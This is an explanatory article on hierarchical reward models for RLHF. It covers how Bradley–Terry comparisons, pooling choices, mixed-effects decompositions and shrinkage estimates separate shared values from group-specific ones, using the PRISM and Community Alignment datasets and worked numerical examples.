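# Hierarchical reward models that separate shared from group-specific values

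## Why split a reward model into shared and group-specific parts?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. They ask human raters to compare or score some responses, fit the model to those judgements, and apply it to responses that no rater has seen. Most reward models use a single function for everybody, as if all raters wanted the same thing. A hierarchical reward model has a part that applies to every rater, plus further parts for how groups and individuals differ from it. Fitting the model to the data includes estimating how large those differences are.

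Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect raters' preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler use of reward models is reranking, where the language model writes several candidate responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Most reward models are language models with one small added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

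### From comparisons to rewards

In the usual set-up a rater sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The rater never states a reward, so the developer needs a rule that links rewards to picks. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a pick depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

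The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change these probabilities, so a reward of 1.5 means little unless it is compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

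To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a loss. Each comparison adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response the rater chose. With the rewards above, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, over many thousands of comparisons, to lower the total.

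The formula can account for disagreement among raters only as chance variation around a single pair of rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as the standard view, in which raters are interchangeable and conflicting answers are noisy observations of one common truth. They grant that it has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. But a reward difference of 1 fits a 73 to 27 split equally well whether all 100 people waver between A and B, or 73 would always pick A and 27 would always pick B.

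### What one pooled reward does to a small group

Suppose a thousand raters each compare A and B once. Nine hundred belong to a large group that weakly prefers A, and 60% of them pick it. The other hundred belong to a small group that strongly prefers B, and only 10% of them pick A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward minus B's is +0.41 for the large group and −2.20 for the small one.

A single reward model fitted to all the raters gives A a probability of 55%, because 540 + 10 = 550 of the 1,000 raters picked A and, with only two responses, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed share. This probability corresponds to a reward difference of +0.20. The prediction is off by 5 percentage points for the large group and by 45 points for the small group, for which the reward difference also has the wrong sign. Collecting ten times as many raters in the same proportions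 would give the same 55%, with more confidence. The problem is also hard to see in the totals, because 360 of the 450 picks for B come from the large group.

The pooled model has to predict A for every rater, which is right for 55% of raters overall but only 10% of the small group. A model with a separate reward for each group would predict A for the large group and B for the small one, and would be right for 63% of raters overall.

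A reward difference of 0.20 is close to a tie, but it can have a large effect once developers use the reward to select responses or train a language model. A reranker choosing between A and B returns A every time, to everyone. RLHF can produce nearly the same result. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If a language model at first wrote A and B equally often, it writes A 55% of the time after training with β at 1, and 88% of the time with β at 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward can grow once a language model has been optimised against it. They also report that many developers replace the raters' individual picks with the majority's choice before fitting any model. Here that would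 leave only the label "A is better" and discard the picks of the 450 people who disagreed.

Real ratings can show the same pattern. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 1,500 people's scores for responses from 21 language models. They then simulated letting 100 randomly drawn participants choose one model for everyone by average score, and measured how well the choice suited different parts of the US sample. When all 100 were white, the choice tended to suit the whole sample better on average than when the 100 were representative, but it suited non-white participants worse. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's top choice when it appeared with three others drawn at random. The simulation chose among finished language models and fitted no rewards, so it is evidence about averaging in general more than about reward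 models.

### Three ways to pool

Complete pooling fits one reward to all raters, regardless of who they are. It uses every judgement and gives the most stable estimates, but a small group's preferences can disappear into an average that looks fine. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an extreme hypothetical case in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model's average prediction of 50% matches the overall rate, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

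The opposite choice is no pooling, which means learning a separate reward for each group or even each rater. This avoids averaging away anyone's preferences, but each estimate rests on few judgements, and whatever the groups have in common has to be learned again for each one. The problem gets worse as the groups get finer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by age and gender alone. If the small group in the example had contained ten raters, the standard error on its share of picks for a single pair of responses would have been over 9 percentage points.

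Partial pooling lies between complete pooling and estimating each group separately. It estimates every group's reward and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group has little data or when the groups differ little from one another. The drawback is that it pulls the estimates for small, unusual groups towards the values of people they disagree with, and these groups are a large part of the reason for not using complete pooling. Partial pooling rests on the assumption that a somewhat biased estimate for a small group will usually be closer to the truth than a very noisy one.

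Hierarchical reward models implement partial pooling by writing the reward as the sum of a shared component, a group component and a personal component. The shared component is the same for every rater and might, for example, be higher for an answer that addresses the question. The group component is the difference between a group's reward and the shared component, and the personal component is the difference between one rater's reward and their group's. These differences can be positive, negative or close to zero, and can vary from response to response. The model reduces to complete pooling if all the differences are fixed at zero, and to no pooling if they can take any size, because each group's or rater's estimate then depends only on its own data.

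The size and sign of the shared part can depend on how the groups are averaged. In the example, the two groups' reward differences were +0.41 and −2.20. Averaging over people gives a shared component of about +0.15 in favour of A, while averaging over groups, with each group counting once, gives about −0.90 in favour of B. Each group's total reward is the same either way, and only its division into shared and group-specific parts changes. So a claim that people have a common reason to prefer A would depend on a convention about averages, at least where groups disagree as sharply as these two do.

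### Two datasets that record who the raters were

Splitting a reward model this way requires data that links each judgement to a person, and much preference data lacks that link. Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, but they are pooled, so users cannot tell one rater's choices from another's. *PRISM-X*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning language models to individual users, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences. Two of these recur in research on hierarchical and rater-conditioned models: PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, and Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at Meta and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

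| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| One judgement | A score from 1 to 100 for each response shown | A choice of one response out of four |
| Total judgements | 27,172 sets of scored responses | 233,319 choices |
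| Median per rater | 6 conversations, 19 judgements | 26 conversations, 67 judgements |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Group labels | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

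PRISM recruited its raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Raters first filled in a survey about themselves, which included briefly describing their values in their own words and writing instructions for how an AI system should behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked each rater to hold six live conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something related to the rater's values, and two on something controversial in the rater's community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that didn't show the numerical score. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers at each later turn.

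A developer who wants Bradley–Terry comparisons can turn four scores into as many as six pairs. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 70 need not mean the same as another's. Using pairs avoids this problem but loses how far apart the scores were. Later turns are less informative because both answers come from the same language model, so the answers are more alike and their scores are closer together.

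Community Alignment asked raters for less with each judgement and collected many more judgements. Zhang and colleagues hired the raters through a data-labelling company, showed them four responses at a time and had them pick the one they personally preferred. A language model wrote the responses, most of them under an instruction to represent diverse values. Raters began with prompts from a fixed list and later wrote their own, and each conversation ran for two to four turns. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing. The figure of 15,000 participants sometimes given for this dataset comes from a separate survey in the same paper, in which the polling company YouGov showed fixed sets of responses to 3,000 people in each of the five countries.

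The number of raters per prompt is probably the most important difference between the datasets for separating a shared component from a group component. In PRISM, every rater wrote their own prompts, and their topics varied somewhat with who they were. For example, older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones, and women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. A difference in scores between two groups may therefore reflect a difference in subject. Subject doesn't explain all the differences between raters, though, because Kirk and colleagues found that they persisted within clusters of near-identical prompts from different people, such as one on whether God exists with seven religious and seven irreligious raters. Community Alignment was designed to address this problem and includes 2,582 prompts that ten or more people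 judged.

Neither set of raters represents the world's population. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US that roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but its raters overall are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English. Community Alignment also required some English, even of raters who worked in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English. Its Indian raters were 69% male and 74% under 35. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked out a more balanced subset of 2,215 raters. They aimed to match each country's generative AI users on age and gender, and national figures on ethnicity. They caution against treating even this subset as fully representative.

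The group labels also need care. "Ethnicity" in Community Alignment means immigrant or non-immigrant in France, Indo-Aryan or Dravidian in India, and a list of racial categories in the US, so a group component for ethnicity cannot carry over from one country to another. Political orientation is missing for many raters. In Italy, 49% either preferred not to answer or said they did not think of themselves in such terms.

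Raters also seldom provide enough data to fit a separate reward model for each of them. Suppose we wanted to estimate how often a rater picks the longer of two responses, and the true answer was half the time. With PRISM's median of 19 judgements, treated as simple two-way picks, the estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With Community Alignment's 67, it would be about 6. A reward model has to capture much more about a person than a preference for length, so it depends heavily on what it can learn from other raters.

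## How does a mixed-effects model separate the shared part from the group part?

Mixed-effects models are a standard statistical tool for data that come in many small, related batches. Each rater's judgements form one such batch, typically 19 judgements in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. A mixed-effects reward model splits the weights that raters give to different features of a response into shared, group and personal components.

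### The decomposition

The model works on features, which are numbers that describe a response. They can be quantities that a person could name, such as length or the number of warnings. With language models they are more often an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. If φ(x, y) stands for the features of response y to prompt x, the reward for rater u in group g is

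r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · (β + b_g + c_u)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. β holds the shared weights, b_g holds group g's differences from the shared weights, and c_u holds rater u's differences from the group's weights. Multiplying out the bracket gives the shared component φ · β, the group component φ · b_g and the personal component φ · c_u.

Recent work on RLHF uses a similar form. For example, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) multiplies a known set of features by a separate vector of weights for each type of person. A mixed-effects model adds the assumption that these vectors vary around a common centre.

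Features also make the model usable on sparse data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that raters usually compare each response only once, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. A reward built from features avoids this problem because a judgement about one response also helps estimate the reward of others with similar features. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is here, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

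Statisticians call β a fixed effect and b_g and c_u random effects, and a model with both kinds is "mixed". "Random" means that the model treats the departures as draws from a distribution with a mean of zero, often a normal distribution, whose spread it estimates along with its other parameters.

Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of Variance*, lists five conflicting definitions of fixed and random effects. In one, an effect is fixed if it is the same for everyone. In another, it is fixed if the researcher is interested in that particular value, and random if the researcher is interested in the population it comes from. In a third, it is fixed if the sample covers the whole population. By these definitions, the five countries in Community Alignment could be fixed for a developer who wants to serve those five, or random for one who sees them as a small sample of the world's countries. Gelman prefers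 the terms "constant" and "varying" coefficients. In the formula above, β is constant, and b_g and c_u vary.

Requiring the groups' departures to average zero puts the shared weights at the centre of the groups' weights. Without this requirement, the split between shared and group parts would not be unique, because you could add a number to a shared weight, subtract the same number from every group's departure, and get exactly the same rewards.

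### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, how fully a response answers the question and how much it warns about risks. The shared weights are β = (1.0, 0.4). Groups A and B are the same size and value full answers equally, but they differ on warnings, with b_A = (0, 0.6) and b_B = (0, −0.6). Group A's weights are therefore (1.0, 1.0) and group B's are (1.0, −0.2), so group B slightly dislikes warnings.

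Now take two responses to the same prompt. The first scores 0.5 higher on answering the question and 1 higher on warnings, a feature difference of (0.5, 1). Leaving individual departures aside:

| | Gap between the two rewards | Probability of preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Group B | 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Mean of the two gaps | 0.9 | 0.71 |

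The personal component c_u shifts these figures for an individual rater. For example, a rater in group B with c_u = (0, −0.4) has a weight of −0.6 on warnings and a gap of −0.1, so they pick the first response 48% of the time.

Fitting the model runs this calculation backwards. A developer sees that 82% of group A and 57% of group B picked the first response, and infers gaps of 1.5 and 0.3. The developer can't tell from these gaps alone which feature the groups disagree about. It helps to add a second comparison, between responses that differ by 1 on answering the question and not at all on warnings. If 73% of each group picks the fuller answer, the gap is 1.0 for both, so both groups have a weight of 1.0 on that feature. The weights on warnings then have to be 1.0 and −0.2. Their average is the shared weight of 0.4, and the distances from the average are the departures of +0.6 and −0.6.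 Real data are noisy and have far more features, so the software looks for the weights that make all the observed picks most probable while penalizing large departures. It still relies on group labels and comparisons that vary in different ways to separate b_g from β.

Separating c_u from chance requires repeated judgements from the same rater. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if each rater's fixed biases determine their answer and the only randomness is in which rater the developer asks. They note that it also follows if the responses have definite values and the randomness is in the act of choosing. One judgement per rater fits both accounts equally well, but twenty from the same person start to show whether that person departs from the group in a consistent direction.

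### Why a pooled reward differs from the shared component

Complete pooling loses the groups' departures, and with comparisons it doesn't quite recover the shared component either. Fitting a single reward to everyone's picks, as in the pipeline that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes, averages the groups' probabilities, while the shared component is an average of their rewards.

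In the example, the average of 0.82 and 0.57 is 0.70, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.83, while the true mean gap is 0.9. The shortfall arises because the logistic curve flattens as probabilities approach 1. A gap of 0.9 would give a probability of 71%. Group A's extra 0.6 raises its probability 11 percentage points above that, while group B's missing 0.6 lowers its probability by 14. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If the departures on warnings were ±1.8 instead of ±0.6, the mean gap would still be 0.9, but the pooled gap would fall to 0.46.

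Pooling also shrinks the gap between responses in some comparisons but not in others. If two responses differ by 0.9 on answering the question and do not differ on warnings, the gap is 0.9 in both groups and so in the pooled data. A pooled model fitted to this comparison and the earlier one would give answering the question a weight of 1.0, but it would give warnings, the feature on which the groups differ, a weight of only 0.33 instead of the true shared weight of 0.4.

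This is a known property of logistic models. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* notes that pooled and group-specific coefficients coincide in linear regression but not in logistic regression, where, if groups differ only in their baseline, the pooled ones lie closer to zero. There is a handy approximation for the size of the effect, due to Zeger and colleagues, which *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses to turn coefficients for particular survey areas into coefficients for the population. Applied to reward gaps, it becomes

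pooled gap ≈ mean gap / √(1 + 0.35 × variance of the gaps between groups)

The variance in the example is 0.6² = 0.36, which gives a pooled gap of 0.85. That is close to the exact value of 0.83, even though the formula assumes normally distributed departures and the example has only two groups.

Pooling doesn't always understate the average effect, however. *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (2018) sets out the assumptions under which the pooled effect is smaller, but it can be larger when the groups are lopsided. In the earlier example, where 900 raters weakly preferred A and 100 strongly preferred B, the pooled gap was +0.20 and the average over people was +0.15. The logistic curve had flattened out for the small group, so the strength of its preference had little effect on the pooled gap.

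### Constants disappear from comparisons

Suppose group A likes AI responses more than group B does, and adds 2 to the reward of every one. Adding the same number to both rewards in a comparison doesn't change the predicted picks, so the data can't be used to detect this difference between the groups. The same is true if the added number depends on the prompt, for example because one group gets extra enjoyment from any conversation about politics. Sun and colleagues therefore claim only that a Bradley–Terry reward model can recover the true reward up to an additive constant.

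Other mixed-effects models don't have this limitation. In the malaria study, each survey area has its own baseline risk, which the model can estimate because the data record whether each person has malaria. A reward model fitted to comparisons can find differences between groups only in how they weigh the features. It can't distinguish a group that finds both responses excellent from a group that finds both offensive if the two groups rank the responses the same way. A developer who wants to know whether all the available responses serve some group badly has to collect data other than comparisons.

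Ratings do keep the constant difference between groups. If group A scores two responses 80 and 60 and group B scores them 50 and 30, the 30-point gap could be because group B is less satisfied or just stricter with numbers. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates reward models to individual raters, who give scores from 0 to 100 and differ both in their baseline and in how widely they spread their scores. Converting PRISM's scores to pairs removes the differences in baseline, along with any real differences in satisfaction.

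### Strong preferences look like consistent answers

The Bradley–Terry model has a fixed amount of chance in it. A reward gap of 1 always means a 73% probability, for everyone. But some raters may be distracted or hurried, or affected by things that the features leave out, and their picks will follow their preferences less closely. A common way to allow for this is to multiply the reward gap by a reliability factor, s, which is lower for noisier raters:

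P(first preferred) = logistic function of (s × reward gap)

The prediction depends only on the product of the reliability s and the weights. Weights of (1.0, −0.2) with a reliability of 1 fit group B's picks just as well as weights of (2.0, −0.4) with a reliability of 0.5. In the second version, group B cares twice as much about everything and answers more erratically. The shared weights would then be (1.5, 0.3) instead of (1.0, 0.4), and group A would appear to care less than average about getting an answer. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions, because they predict the same picks for every pair of responses. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) states the general rule that, in models of choice, the data determine preferences only up to a choice of zero point and scale.

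Researchers have mistaken differences in noise between groups for differences in effects. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, illustrated the danger with promotion records for 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Separate logistic models suggested that each additional article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, which looks like discrimination. But all the women's coefficients were closer to zero than the men's, as they would be if unmeasured factors played a larger part in women's careers. Allison then fitted a model with the same underlying coefficients for both sexes but different amounts of noise, and the data did not clearly rule it out (p = 0.13). With samples of this size, that is weak evidence that the effects were equal, but it does show that the gap in the original coefficients proved little.

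Allison handles this by assuming that at least one feature has the same true weight in every group. The ratio of the groups' estimated weights on that feature then gives the ratio of their noise, which a developer can use to correct all the other weights. In the example, a developer who assumes that both groups care equally about getting an answer could conclude that they are equally noisy and that their difference over warnings is real. If group A's weight on warnings is positive and group B's is negative, the developer can conclude that they disagree about warnings even without this assumption, because noise can shrink a weight but cannot change its sign.

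More elaborate models don't remove the problem. Economists who study consumer choice have built several that are meant to estimate differences in taste separately from differences in noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that none of them succeeds. If some people answer less noisily than others, all of their weights look larger, so the weights are correlated across people. But weights can be correlated for many other reasons. Buyers of appliances who respond strongly to rebates, for instance, also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. A model that allows only noise as a source of correlation will attribute all the correlation to noise. A systematic review, *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, recommends two of the models that Hess and Train criticise as ways to separate taste from noise. It also suggests comparing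 ratios of weights, which is sounder because the noise cancels out of a ratio. Group B, for example, would give up 0.2 units of answering the question to avoid one unit of warnings, however carefully its members answer.

A developer training a reward model can mistake a difference in values for a lack of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes reliability factors as a common way to model variation among raters, but cautions that a single number per rater is restrictive. Suppose a developer gives everyone the shared weights from the example and lets only reliability differ. The first comparison then fits perfectly with a reliability of 1.67 for group A and 0.33 for group B. This makes group B look careless, when its members actually dislike warnings. The developer could catch the mistake in the second comparison, where both groups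 pick the fuller answer 73% of the time, but only by checking the fit feature by feature.

None of this harms predictions about a given group, because they depend only on the product. But it matters when someone adds or averages rewards across groups, because a group that answers consistently has larger estimated weights and so counts for more than a group that cares just as much but answers less consistently.

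### The shared part depends on who was sampled

Because the departures must average zero, β is the average of the weights of the groups in the data. If a developer adds a third group with the same preferences as group B, the shared weight on warnings drops from 0.4 to 0.2. With one group A and six groups like B, it is about −0.03. Each group's own weights stay the same, and only the baseline for measuring departures changes.

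The shared component of a model fitted to PRISM is thus an average over mostly Western, English-speaking raters, while that of a model fitted to Community Alignment is an average over raters from five countries. The two could differ even if each model described its own raters perfectly. The shared weight on answering the question stays at 1.0 however many groups like A or B join the sample, because they all agree on it. So a shared weight that stays the same when the sample changes is better evidence of agreement than a large one, although this can be checked only for the kinds of group that have been sampled.

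Extending the shared component to other people requires the further assumption that the groups in the data are a fair sample of a larger family. Gelman describes a study of five medical treatments that researchers first think are the only ones in existence and later recognise as part of a larger family. The estimates for the five treatments don't change, but the estimated spread among them now also describes treatments that nobody has tested. Similarly, a model fitted to five countries can be used to guess the value for a sixth, centred on β with a margin set by the spread among the five. The guess is only as good as the assumption that the sixth country resembles a random draw from the same source.

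*A Statistical Perspective* argues that the main difficulty with diverse raters is deciding what to estimate. It names an average, a subgroup reward, a personal reward and a robust way of combining them as candidates. A mixed-effects model can supply the first three from one fit, but calling β "shared" doesn't settle which one a developer should use.

### From one common ranking to personal ones

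Researchers were fitting mixed-effects models to crowdsourced comparisons before reward models for language models became common. A well-developed example is *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), which starts from HodgeRank, a method that finds one common score per item and treats whatever doesn't fit as inconsistency. Some of that inconsistency consists of cycles, where the crowd prefers item A to B, B to C and C to A. People who apply different criteria can together produce such cycles even if each of them is consistent. Xu and colleagues wanted to trace the inconsistency to the people responsible for it.

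In their model, user u's choice between items i and j depends on

φ_i · (η + ξ_u) − φ_j · (η + ξ_u) + γ_u

Here η corresponds to β, and ξ_u is a deviation that can be specific to one user or shared by a category of users, such as an occupation. The term γ_u is position bias, a habit of clicking on the left or the right. This constant doesn't cancel because it applies to a side of the screen and so enters the comparison only once.

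Where a textbook random-effects model gives everyone at least a small departure, Xu and colleagues assumed that most people follow the common preference and only a few depart from it markedly. They therefore wanted most of the departures to be exactly zero. To find out which ones should not be, they used linearized Bregman iterations, which work as follows:

1. All the weights start at zero.
2. At each step the algorithm measures how the predictions miss the observed choices, and moves the common weights η a little in the direction that reduces the error.
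3. For each user or group it also keeps a running total, z, of the changes that would improve the predictions for that user or group alone.
4. The departure ξ_u stays at exactly zero until the length of z exceeds 1. After that it equals κ × (1 − 1/length of z) × z, where κ is a constant that the researcher sets.

The common preference therefore appears first, and departures from it are added one by one as the evidence for them accumulates. A single run produces a path of models, from one ranking for everybody to a separate ranking for each person. (In the group's earlier conference paper, *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016), the path began from the finished HodgeRank solution instead of from zero.) Models at the far end of the path usually overfit, meaning they reproduce quirks in the data that won't recur. Xu and colleagues therefore chose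 where to stop by cross-validation. They repeatedly set part of the data aside and ran the algorithm on the rest, then picked the stopping time with the lowest average error on the parts set aside.

In one test, Xu and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and described each film by 18 genres. They grouped users by 21 occupations and recorded the order in which the groups departed from the common preference. Farmers, artists and tradespeople departed first, and homemakers, writers and the self-employed last. This order doesn't reliably rank how unusual each occupation's tastes are. The running total in step 3 sums over a group's comparisons, so a group that supplies more of them can cross the threshold sooner even if its tastes differ no more from the common preference. A few people's tastes can also sway the result for a small group, and the subset that Xu and colleagues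 selected had 420 users, an average of 20 per occupation. They took the closeness of homemakers and writers to the common preference as a sign that such people were among the site's main users. If that is right, the common preference was close to theirs partly because they had supplied so much of the data.

Xu and colleagues report no score on held-out data for the occupation analysis, so it is unclear whether the 21 group components improved prediction. They did compare the version with a departure for each user against seven methods that learn one ranking for everybody. The table gives each method's held-out pairwise accuracy, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. This is the share of comparisons not used in fitting for which the model picks the preferred item.

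| Data | Mixed-effects model (Bradley–Terry version) | HodgeRank | Best of the seven one-ranking methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices by 100 users | 82% | 69% | 69% |
| MovieLens, 100 films and 420 users | 67% | 56% | 58% |
| Image quality, one reference image | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| Attractiveness of 261 colleges, 340 raters | 74% | 69% | 69% |

The MovieLens result is the most relevant to reward models because every test comparison involved at least one film absent from the training data, much as a reward model has to score new responses. A single ranking shared by all users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and adding personal departures from that ranking improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Every user had rated at least 20 of the films, so the result supports personal components for people who have already supplied some data, but it doesn't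 show how well the model would predict a new user's preferences.

The gain on image quality probably has less to do with taste. Several people in that dataset had clicked on the left-hand image every time, one of them 96 times out of 96. Xu and colleagues found that the crowdsourcing platform had preselected the left button, so a lazy participant could accept the default. A model with a term for position bias can predict such clicks, unlike HodgeRank, which has no such term. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from that term and how much from real differences in how people judge images.

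On the same data, a poorly chosen model can make carelessness look like a difference in values. Xu and colleagues also fitted a version that codes each choice as +1 or −1 and predicts it by linear regression. Of the ten people it identified as having the most distinctive preferences, nine were clicking on one side almost all the time. To predict +1 for every pair, the linear model has to cancel the common preference completely, which it can do only by giving the user the exact opposite personal preference. In the Bradley–Terry version, a large position bias is enough by itself because it pushes every probability close to 1 whatever the items are, so that version didn't identify the one-sided clickers as people with unusual tastes.

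The assumption that most people conform has mixed support in these experiments. For the colleges, the linear version found only nine raters out of 340 with distinct rankings at its chosen stopping point, which fits a broad consensus with a few exceptions. The Bradley–Terry version predicted better and found more than nine such raters. In the simulation, Xu and colleagues gave each user a 40% chance of departing from the consensus on each of ten features, so almost every user departed on at least one, and the method still beat the alternatives by a wide margin. It seems to work even when people conform less than it assumes.

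Mixed-effects models can also smooth the labels themselves. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator to analyze clinicians' annotations of ambiguous questions in mental healthcare. Fitting a separate model for each question risked overfitting, so the method pooled information about each annotator across questions. This smoothed the labels while keeping important differences between the clinicians.

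## How do the data decide how far each group departs from the average?

Xu and colleagues kept most departures at exactly zero. A more common approach is to shrink every group's departure towards zero, using a short formula to set the amount.

### The shrinkage weight

In the earlier example, the groups' average weight on warnings was 0.4. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to another group's comparisons alone and gets a weight of 1.2. This group may care more about warnings than most, but the estimate may also be high by chance, especially if it is based on only a few comparisons.

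Two variances describe these possibilities. The between-group variance, τ², is how widely the groups' true weights are spread around their average. The sampling variance, V, is how much this group's estimate would vary if the developer collected the same number of comparisons again and again. Partial pooling combines the group's own estimate with the average:

partially pooled estimate = ω × group's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

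The shrinkage weight ω runs from 0, which is complete pooling, to 1, which is no pooling. A higher ω lets in more sampling noise, which adds ω²V to the expected squared error. A lower ω pulls groups away from their true weights, which adds (1 − ω)²τ² on average over the groups. The total is lowest where its derivative, 2ωV − 2(1 − ω)τ², equals zero, and solving for ω gives

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* shows that Bayes' theorem gives the same formula if the true weights and the sampling errors both follow normal distributions.

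Suppose τ² is 0.25, which puts most groups' true weights within 1 of the average, and V is 4/n for a group with n comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives roughly this value of V when the two responses differ by 1 on warnings and the picks split about evenly. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error over all groups.

| Comparisons (n) | V | ω | Partially pooled estimate | Typical error, partial pooling | Typical error, no pooling | Typical error, complete pooling |
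|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The estimate keeps only a fifth of the group's apparent departure from the average with four comparisons, but most of it with a hundred. The estimate is just as sensitive to τ². With 16 comparisons, it would be 0.43 if the groups barely differed (τ² = 0.01) and 1.15 if they differed greatly (τ² = 4).

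### Estimating the spread between groups

The developer has to estimate τ² from the data. The groups' separate estimates vary partly because the groups differ and partly because each estimate is noisy, so their variance should be about τ² plus the average V. If the estimates have a variance of 0.50 and the average V is 0.25, then τ² is about 0.25. If their variance is only 0.20, the subtraction gives a negative number, and the usual practice is to set τ² to zero and pool completely. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) expresses the same idea as a ratio of noise to observed spread. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more of the apparent differences noise explains, and the more shrinkage is justified.

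Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates from the data the prior distribution that a Bayesian would otherwise specify beforehand. The classic example is the James–Stein estimator of 1961, which applies to four or more unknown quantities, each measured once with normal noise of the same known size. It shrinks the measurements towards their mean, which gives a lower total expected squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. This holds even if the quantities are unrelated, but the error for a particular quantity can increase.

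A fully Bayesian model treats τ as another unknown. The developer gives τ a prior, which is a distribution over its plausible values, and the model averages over those values instead of relying on a single estimate. This helps when the best single estimate is zero, because fixing τ at zero removes every difference between groups from the model. For developers who still want a single estimate, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, describes priors that keep the estimate above zero but let it come as close to zero as the data suggest.

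A ridge penalty produces the same shrinkage in a form more familiar to people who train neural networks. The developer adds λ times the sum of the squared departures to the loss, where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the group's own estimate is 0.8 above the average, and near that point the loss behaves like (b − 0.8)²/(2V), where b is the group's departure. Adding λb² moves the minimum to

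b = 0.8 × (1/V) / (1/V + 2λ)

This equals 0.8 × ω when λ = 1/(2τ²), so a τ² of 0.25 corresponds to a λ of 2. Choosing λ therefore means assuming how much the groups differ. Developers often try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts held-out data best, which indirectly estimates τ². The penalty also keeps the estimates finite. Without pooling, if a group has only four comparisons and picks the response with more warnings every time, its loss keeps falling as the weight on warnings rises, so the estimated weight is infinite.

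### Why five countries are too few

Community Alignment has thousands of raters but only five countries, so an estimate of how much countries differ rests on just five observations. Even if a developer knew the five countries' weights exactly and found that their variance was 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for τ² would run from 0.09 to 2.1, assuming countries' weights follow a normal distribution. Noise in the countries' weights adds more uncertainty. If τ² and V are both 0.25, the subtraction method has about a 26% chance of returning zero even though the countries differ.

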